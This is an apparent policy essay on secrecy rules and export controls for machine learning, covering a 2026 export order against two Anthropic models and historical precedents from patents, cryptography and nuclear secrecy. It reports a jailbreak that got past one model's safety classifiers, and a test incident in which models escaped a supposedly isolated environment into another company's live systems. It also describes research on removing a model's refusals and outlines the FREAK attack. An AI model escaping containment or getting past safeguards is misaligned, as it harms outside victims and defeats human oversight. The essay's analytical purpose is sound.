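Government secrecy rules for machine learning could be much stricter than what companies do now, because trade secrecy is weaker than the controls on restricted data. A company cannot stop a rival from discovering the same method independently and publishing it. Engineers change jobs, and California, where many of the laboratories are, refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid them to join a competitor. The company can also publish whenever it sees an advantage. A "born secret" rule for machine learning would stop independent discoverers from publishing and take the decision to publish away from the company. Most of the rule's added burden would come from those two changes.

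### The settlement of 1985

American universities have some protection against such a rule, won after disputes over cryptography and other research in the early 1980s. In August 1982 Defense Department officials forced the withdrawal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded that the country would gain more from staying ahead in research than from trying to hide it.

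In September 1985 President Reagan accepted most of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university, the government must classify it, so officials have to make a formal decision, usually in advance, and cannot rely on vague warnings about unclassified work.

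The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The export rules similarly exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

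A doctoral student who devises a new optimiser and means to publish it can explain it to a Chinese colleague without an export licence. An engineer at a company who devises the same optimiser and means to keep it secret has no such exemption. If the Commerce Department controlled that kind of technology, explaining it to a Chinese colleague would be a deemed export, which the law treats like sending the method to China. The department does not currently control most training methods in this way, so the engineer usually needs no licence either, but the government could change that without changing the student's exemption.

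The exemption depends on the freedom to publish, so company scientists qualify if their employer lets them publish, and a professor can lose the exemption by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. The leading laboratories keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so the 1985 settlement no longer protects their most important work. The settlement is also only a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it, and Congress could still pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

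### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the idea of a deemed export to the use of a commercial model. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

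Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had introduced an earlier version to 12 American firms in April, later got the administration's approval for a list of 111 organisations, and then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when officials asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

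Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source also said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

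Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Bloomberg in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). In export law, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The requirement therefore covered a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

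Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the danger and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Users lost access at about ten that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

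On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use it. The exemption did not mention Fable.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks, work with the government on security for future models, and report malicious use. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

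### How serious was the danger?

The government never published its evidence, so its case is known mainly from statements by officials and advisers. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote the next day that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between Fable and Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when he refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had itself asked for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

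There may have been another reason. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos, which might have let it copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the fault in Fable.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

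Anthropic answered that the fault was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert who read Amazon's report reached a similar view.

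Katie Moussouris runs the firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers tested the models on code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and that the models gave the kind of help people need to repair software. She argues that no developer can remove that ability without making a model worse at defence, because anyone who repairs a flaw must first find it.

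Moussouris had seen a similar mistake when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. The wording was so broad that it also covered researchers who reported flaws to a manufacturer or helped the victims of an attack. She served on the American team that spent years negotiating exemptions for these researchers.

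More than a hundred security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media also reports criticism of the signatories. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some of them had earlier presented Mythos as a serious threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

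Korman's criticism has some force. The better Fable is than other models, the more defenders lost by going without it for 18 days, but the stronger the government's grounds for worry. The same reasoning counts against the government, which left alone other models that could reproduce the reported results. An official told Axios that those models were not a threat because they were below Mythos's level. That is a reason to guard Mythos, but it does not explain why the faults in Amazon's report were dangerous.

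Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes a better argument for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a bypass might give foreigners serious hacking abilities, it was cautious to stop access at once and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Nobody could be sure on the evening of 12 June how far the bypass could be extended. A shutdown can also be reversed, as 1 July confirmed, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may not be.

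This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days. The reported behaviour could be checked against other models fairly quickly, and caution does not explain why the order had to cover every ally and every foreign employee. Other observers shared EFF's suspicion that the order was a punishment. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed their dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the government's assessment.

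### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security notes that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Applying an export control to a hosted model was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the concern about military intelligence reasonable for a model with these abilities, but knows of no precedent for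 using that ground to exclude every foreigner in the world.

The law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic's engineers can work directly with the weights, so a rule against releasing weights could plausibly cover its foreign staff. But a customer only sends questions and receives answers, without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be a considerable stretch to call this a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

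The government might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the compiled form of source code that computers run and people can hardly read. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory, under which some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a tool that attacks computer networks. This theory would give the government grounds to block those answers. To block all use by foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough, which was the point in dispute.

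Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". EFF also objected on free speech grounds. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The department lifted the order a week later, so the government never had to establish that it was legal.

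### A fast switch and a blunt rule

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. In June the chokepoint was a company, Anthropic, which held the only authorised copies of the weights outside its cloud suppliers' machines and obeyed the government the same evening. The government never had that kind of control over encryption, because no agreement with Phil Zimmermann could have removed PGP from computers abroad.

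After the shutdown, a customer who had saved Fable's answers during its four days on sale could still use them to train another model. The order would not have worked on an open-weight model. Open-weight developers were months behind, and 18 days is too short to show whether foreign customers would have switched to them permanently.

Most of the order's immediate harm fell on people it was not aimed at. The government was worried about hostile foreign users, but American customers also lost both models, largely because of haste. A company with months to prepare could ask users for proof of citizenship, as some arms manufacturers do with their staff. Its business customers would still have a lot of work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises firms to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a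 foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

More time would not have solved the problem for Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that among leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022, 38 per cent of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many will since have become citizens or permanent residents, so they would not count as foreign persons, but a lasting rule of this kind would still affect a large part of the workforce. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that Chinese-born researchers would go home, but the order ended too soon to test his prediction.

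Fable remained less useful after the order ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests when people write and repair ordinary software. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which answers them instead. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a broader fear among security experts that companies will remove useful abilities from future models to avoid the same treatment.

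The episode also gave the government influence over companies that had received no order. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the White House's request, after sharing their names with officials. It objected to the practice as a long-term arrangement. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. A company with products to sell and investors to reassure has much more to lose than the cryptographers who could ignore the NSA's advice on their papers.

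## Which costs of secrecy would recur, and which would not

The cost of Fable's 18-day shutdown was obvious because customers knew which model they had lost. Most spillover costs of secrecy are harder to see, since they consist of inventions nobody made and dangers nobody reported. Economists and historians have still documented several. A cost would recur under restrictions on machine learning only if its original cause were present again.

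### Inventions that nobody built on

The best measurements come from patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography, among other fields. On 30 November 1945 a single decision lifted nearly all of them.

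Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end as a natural experiment. By then, applications from 1940 had usually been secret for years, and those from 1945 for only a few months. Gross, an economist at Duke University, found the orders in government archives, matched them to 6,353 patents later granted, and counted how often other patents cited each one. Patent examiners cite earlier inventions that closely resemble a new one, so citations are a rough measure of how much work followed.

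When the inventor of a secret patent had no wartime research contract, later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite it if it dated from 1945 rather than 1940, relative to other patents of the same class and year. Most of the gap came from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The gap then faded, which suggests that the inventions missed a generation of follow-on work but were not permanently forgotten. Government contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with approved suppliers.

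Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Gross's estimates imply that a company was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in the late 1940s if all its wartime applications in that field had become secret than if hardly any had. The drop was largest for small companies and those without contracts. These companies may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents, but Gross thinks this less likely, because large companies are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets.

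Some products also reached the market late. Gross searched the catalogues of DuPont, the company with the most secrecy orders, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About one in ten of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

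The secrecy orders achieved their purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the secrecy was ending.

A second study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), examines peacetime secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study uses citations to the older public patents that the secret ones built on. Suppose a secret radar patent of 1988 improved on a public one of 1983. If secrecy kept other inventors from continuing that line of work, the 1983 patent should have received fewer citations from 1988 onwards than a similar patent whose successor was made public.

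They compared 505 of these older patents with 1,244 others of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations up to that point. While the secrecy lasted, the 505 received fewer citations than the others, by 41 per cent of the average for the whole sample. Five years after it ended, the shortfall was 45 per cent. A statistical model better suited to counts gave 29 and 33 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

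People outside defence lost the most. Citations from organisations without Defense Department research contracts fell by about 70 per cent of their average, compared with 27 per cent for contractors. Inventors within 500 kilometres showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could learn from neighbours what more distant inventors could learn only by reading. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2020), the working paper that preceded the study, reported that government agencies were an exception and kept developing the secret lines of work.

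In both studies, inventors were about to make public something that outsiders had no other good way to learn. A university group with a new training method is in the same position. If a rule stopped it from publishing, other universities and small companies would lose the most, while a laboratory inside a government programme might still get to read the paper. The leading AI companies, however, already withhold most of their best methods, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to secrecy that a company chooses for itself. Applying the 41 per cent to OpenAI's or Google's unpublished methods would count a loss that has already happened.

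Some of the follow-on work lost to secrecy would be work that the restriction was meant to prevent. For example, Moonshot AI built on the Muon optimiser and roughly halved the compute needed to train a large model. A government that had suppressed Muon to protect a chip limit would have regarded preventing this as a success. The unintended loss would have been Muon's other uses, such as training small models for medicine or translation. Counting citations cannot distinguish between these two kinds of lost work.

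The patent studies may understate the loss in another way. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no effect for secrecy orders lasting less than a year, but those orders did not delay publication. The Patent Office at the time published applications only when it granted them, which usually took about two years. Machine-learning researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, and others may use the results within weeks, so a year's delay would hold back several rounds of work.

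Neither study shows how much secrecy slowed technology as a whole. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945, so his figures do not measure the effects of nuclear secrecy. He also found that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total damage was limited, although he had no clean comparison group. Some large companies may have gained, because secrecy also kept ideas from their competitors. A machine learning company might benefit in the same way if it had enough chips to rediscover the results it could no longer read.

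### Researchers who avoid a subject

A researcher may drop a subject without receiving a secrecy order, especially if nobody can say what is forbidden. Defence agencies gave patent examiners a list of sensitive technologies, but the list was classified. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, a 1971 version, since made public, included solar generators, computer-aided design and the rapid production of photographic prints. An inventor of photographic equipment could hardly have guessed that the military might be interested. Some of the companies in Gross's study may have changed fields for this reason, after learning of the risk from a first order.

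The evidence of what secrecy cost cryptography around 1980 is mostly anecdotal. Leonard Adleman feared that NSA funding would bring secrecy, and lawyers at MIT and Stanford worried about what their researchers could say in public. But the field did not shrink, and cryptographers held the first of their annual CRYPTO conferences in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association the following year. The field might have grown faster without the NSA's pressure, but nobody counted the students who chose a safer subject.

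Researchers have sometimes said openly that they were withholding results. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious weakness in a system for protecting digital video. He refused to publish the details because he feared prosecution under an American copyright law when he next visited the United States. The manufacturers and their customers therefore did not get his analysis of the flaw.

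Recent American investigations of scientists with ties to China provide more systematic evidence. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions and involved no stolen secrets. In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, over Chinese affiliations he had not listed on a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after the Energy Department told them he had not been required to list them. If federal prosecutors could misread the disclosure rule, other scientists had good reason to avoid anything that might appear to break it.

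The department ended the programme in February 2022. Around that time, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Professors who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and some who wanted to avoid grants will have applied anyway.

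Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied the publications, rather than the statements, of more than 113,000 American scientists between 2010 and 2021. The National Institutes of Health began investigations in 2018, and scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues then became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The difference was larger when the comparison took account of how influential the papers were. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because the comparison group had also worked with colleagues abroad.

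This kind of avoidance seems to result from a severe penalty, an unclear boundary and an easy alternative. Machine learning offers alternatives, because someone who can improve language models can also work on weather forecasts or proteins. The penalty and the boundary depend on how legislators write the rule. Under ControlAI's draft bill, with its life sentences and its test of whether work is "materially connected" with a dangerous skill, all three would be present. A limit on training compute has a much clearer boundary, since a professor whose experiments use a millionth of the permitted operations knows that the law does not apply.

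Investigators singled out people for their foreign ties, whatever they were studying, so the evidence on China is a poor guide to how most researchers would react to a rule on training methods. It is a much better guide to the effects of a deemed-export rule, under which a laboratory would have to check the nationality of everyone who sees a method. Such a rule could do more damage in machine learning than the investigations did in the life sciences, because so many leading machine learning researchers in America took their first degree in China.

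### Weaker security for everyone

The American encryption rules caused another kind of harm, which appeared long after the government dropped them. In the 1990s companies could freely export only weak encryption, so the designers of the standard that protects web traffic included special "export" settings. One of these capped the public keys used to start a connection at 512 bits. Software makers left the settings in place after the rules changed in 2000, because removing them might have cut off customers with old software.

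In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and the United States showed how to exploit this with an attack they called FREAK. It works against someone whose internet traffic passes through a network that the attacker controls:

1. The victim's browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection. The attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The website still supports the old setting, so it replies with a 512-bit key.
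3. A bug in many browsers causes them to accept the weak key, although they never asked for one.
4. The attacker splits the key's number into its two prime factors, which reveals the secret that protects the connection.

The last step took about seven and a half hours on rented computers and cost around $100. Many websites kept the same weak key for days or weeks, so one calculation could expose many connections. When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's, still accepted export-grade keys.

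Two months later, some of the same researchers and others published the Logjam attack, which used an export setting for the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It did not need a faulty browser, because the website digitally signed the numbers it sent but not the choice of weak encryption, so the browser had no reliable way to notice that someone had changed its request. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites with secure connections were vulnerable, and most of these used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

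No victims of either attack are publicly known, and software makers quickly removed the settings. But Americans had used weakened software for 15 years because their government had once wanted to read foreigners' messages.

The harm from FREAK arose because the law encouraged companies to put a weakness into software that everyone shared. A secrecy rule for machine learning would not do that, and neither do most chip controls. After 2022 Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips that it could legally sell to Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800, and its engineers had to work around the slower connections between chips. But slower chips in a Chinese data centre do not expose computers elsewhere to attack, so FREAK is a misleading guide to the effects of such rules.

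The Clipper chip would be a better guide if governments required every AI chip to contain a device for monitoring or disabling it. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed a law that would require exported chips to report their location. That August, Nvidia's head of security, David Reber, compared built-in kill switches to the Clipper chip and argued that they would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, and a device that only reports a location is much less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down. Still, an attacker who found a flaw in a compulsory shutdown mechanism could affect every data centre that had bought the chips, and hardware already in use is hard to replace.

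A more likely harm to security is that defenders lose good tools. Woodward and Rogoyski describe several early successes. In July 2025 Big Sleep, a Google system, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of devices. Attackers already knew about the flaw, but Google's discovery allowed the developers to fix it before the attackers used it. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation heavily in their security work saved over two million dollars per breach on average. Those organisations probably had better security in other ways too, so not all of the saving can be attributed to AI.

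Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on poorly funded organisations with old systems, which cannot adopt AI defences even though AI strengthens their attackers. They argue that a country would be in a similar position if another state's export decision cut its defenders off from frontier models. Attacks are also getting cheaper. In March 2026 the British cybersecurity agency reported that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 with a public model. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates would gain little from a model that finds new flaws.

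AI safety researchers would lose access to the inner workings of models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined how 13 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion weights, refuse harmful requests. In each model, refusal depended largely on one pattern in its internal calculations. Removing the pattern made the model comply with almost anything, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers could not have done this through a commercial service that returns only text. A ban on open weights would have prevented a finding that helps engineers design sturdier safeguards but also gives anyone with a model's weights an easy way to remove its refusals.

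Restricting access to company-run models would mostly extend the obstacles that people who test them already face. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith. Testers had reported that companies' terms of use discouraged this testing. A government licence would be one more permission for testers to obtain, though a well-written law could also guarantee access that companies currently refuse.

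The cryptography controls are a poor guide to how much defenders would lose. They withheld a purely protective tool that foreign customers could also get from other suppliers. A restricted model that finds security flaws may have no equivalent for several months, and some of the people who lose access would have used it for attacks. Restricting it could therefore harm defenders more than the cryptography controls did, but it would also prevent more harm.

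### Hidden dangers and secrets that last too long

According to Secrecy News (2021), Wellerstein traces the first debates about the achievements and hazards of nuclear secrecy to the Manhattan Project or shortly before it. His history and other records show that secrecy repeatedly hid dangers from the people exposed to them.

Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the American nuclear programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most without their informed consent. The doctors wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, because thousands of workers were handling it. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed colleagues to keep secret any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not mention any risk that a foreign government would learn something useful.

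The Energy Department released the details only after 1993, when its new head, Hazel O'Leary, made public more information than the department and its predecessors had in their entire history. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's book, the experiments had helped set the limits on workers' exposure to radiation, so for decades outside scientists could not fully examine the evidence behind a public safety standard.

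Fallout was harder to hide. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had expected. As Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts, all 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, got radiation sickness from the fallout, and one died that September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the boat, and physicists abroad used the results to work out part of the bomb's design. The same chemical information that was medically useful therefore also revealed weapons secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish its own account of the danger until February 1955.

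In these cases the organisation that created the danger also decided what was secret, and people outside it could not check. A rule against misusing secrecy is not enough, because outsiders can seldom tell why a document is secret without reading it. President Nixon issued such a rule in 1972, forbidding officials to use secrecy to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment.

AI companies already come close to meeting this condition when they test models on their own premises. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that occurred while it was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login details, found an unknown flaw and got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They add that regulators give too little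 attention to how companies use models before and after release.

That incident had an outside victim who could speak publicly, but a similar failure confined to OpenAI's network would not have. If a law treated the results of dangerous-capability tests as state secrets, companies would need permission to warn each other about such failures, and some would probably welcome a reason not to. The danger is smaller once a model is on sale, because thousands of customers can discover its faults. A bad model can therefore be found sooner than the effects of plutonium were, since those can take decades to appear.

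Secrecy can also harm decisions inside an organisation. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempts at international nuclear control after 1945. Hatz reports that they concluded secrecy can severely damage deliberation and destroy the trust that cooperation requires. If only a few cleared officials know what a model can do, fewer colleagues can correct their mistakes.

Secrecy also tends to outlast the reasons for it. Under the wartime patent programme, any one of four agencies could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took between two and six months. One official wrote at the time that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Gross found that only 311 of 4,837 secrecy orders in the records of the main wartime research agency were marked as lifted individually. Two patent applications on cryptography remained secret until 2000.

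Secrecy orders on patent applications have required annual renewal since 1951, but a backlog has still built up. The 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024 equal about 18 years of new orders at that year's rate. Deliberate reviews can work better. In 1944 the War Production Board reexamined about 1,700 applications that it had wanted kept secret, and by September 1945 officials had lifted nearly all of the orders on them.

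The same bias toward secrecy would almost certainly appear in machine learning, because an official who releases a dangerous method too early will get more blame than one who keeps a harmless method secret for years. The field moves so fast that many secrets would become pointless within a year or two, as rivals published equivalents. Each outdated secret would do less harm than an old nuclear one, since researchers could use the rival's version. But people bound by the secrecy rules might still be unable to discuss something that everyone else was using, as happened to American laser fusion scientists with clearances.

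### Work and people moving abroad

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study Congress had requested. Its 16-member committee included a former deputy director of the NSA as well as people from industry and universities, and most members received classified briefings. The committee concluded that the advantages of more widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the government should gradually relax its export controls without abolishing them.

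The committee could not say exactly how much business the controls had cost. It thought they plausibly affected at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year, and it expected that figure to grow. The estimate covered sales at stake, not just those already lost to foreign companies. It also found that the controls made strong encryption harder to get inside the United States, because companies did not want to maintain separate versions of a product.

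Foreign suppliers did multiply. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. Many of these products would have appeared anyway as the internet spread, but some American companies moved work abroad because of the rules. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, the firm that sold the MIT encryption method, announced an Australian subsidiary built around two local programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson. They had already written a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, one of the most widely used in the world. RSA was paying them to write software that its staff in the United States could have written but not freely exported.

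A company could easily move encryption work abroad because it needed only a few programmers with ordinary computers. Training a frontier model requires a huge data centre, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. An American laboratory trying to escape its government's rules would have few places to go, and the government could stop it from taking its chips abroad. The leading companies would therefore leave less readily than the cryptographic precedent suggests. Smaller firms that adapt existing models could move much more easily.

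Customers can also switch to suppliers in other countries, even if no company moves. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. After the June 2026 directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Europe cannot quickly produce a frontier model, but its governments and companies can use open-weight Chinese models and keep them whatever Washington or Beijing later decides.

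People are the most mobile part of the industry. Early in the Cold War the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom it suspected of communism, and largely confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case is famous because he was exceptional, but a restriction that drives out even one such person may do more harm than it prevents.

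Xie and colleagues analysed publication records and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after the China Initiative began. About two thirds of those who left went to China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a more recent finding from Stanford's *AI Index* that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. That figure counts arrivals, so it does not show that researchers already there are leaving. Visa rules, cuts to research funding and better jobs elsewhere could explain much of the fall. But it suggests that the United States can no longer assume that foreign experts will replace the ones it excludes.

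### When papers stay free but experiments cost more

A chip limit would not require keeping any paper secret, so it would avoid many of the harms described so far. It could still prevent research by making experiments too expensive. Neither precedent offers a good measure of that harm, because encryption needed little computing power and the Atomic Energy Commission often supplied universities with nuclear material for approved work. The nearest nuclear example may be an American programme, begun in 1978, to persuade operators of research reactors to stop using bomb-grade uranium. Operators have since converted or closed about a hundred such reactors, but no study like Gross's seems to have counted the experiments they gave up.

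Genetics provides better evidence on how the price of research tools affects research. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made it easier and cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues compared research based on those mice with research on similar mice that the agreements did not cover. Cheaper access brought in new researchers and led to a wider variety of projects, without reducing the number of new mouse types created. If machine learning responds similarly, more expensive computing would keep out newcomers and unusual ideas first, while established groups continued their work.

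Many academics already have little computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and only about 10 per cent could use H100 chips. The sample is small, and researchers short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how to reproduce the training of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, in 18 days on four chips. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. By the usual rule of thumb, such a run takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. A university with a modest budget can therefore study how small models learn, but it cannot check whether a result still holds for frontier models unless someone lends it far more equipment.

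Governments have begun to lend researchers computing equipment. The National Science Foundation started a pilot programme in January 2024 that gives them time on public and donated machines. In July 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol, a public supercomputer with 5,448 advanced chips. That is a lot by university standards, but only about a twentieth of a typical frontier cluster in 2026.

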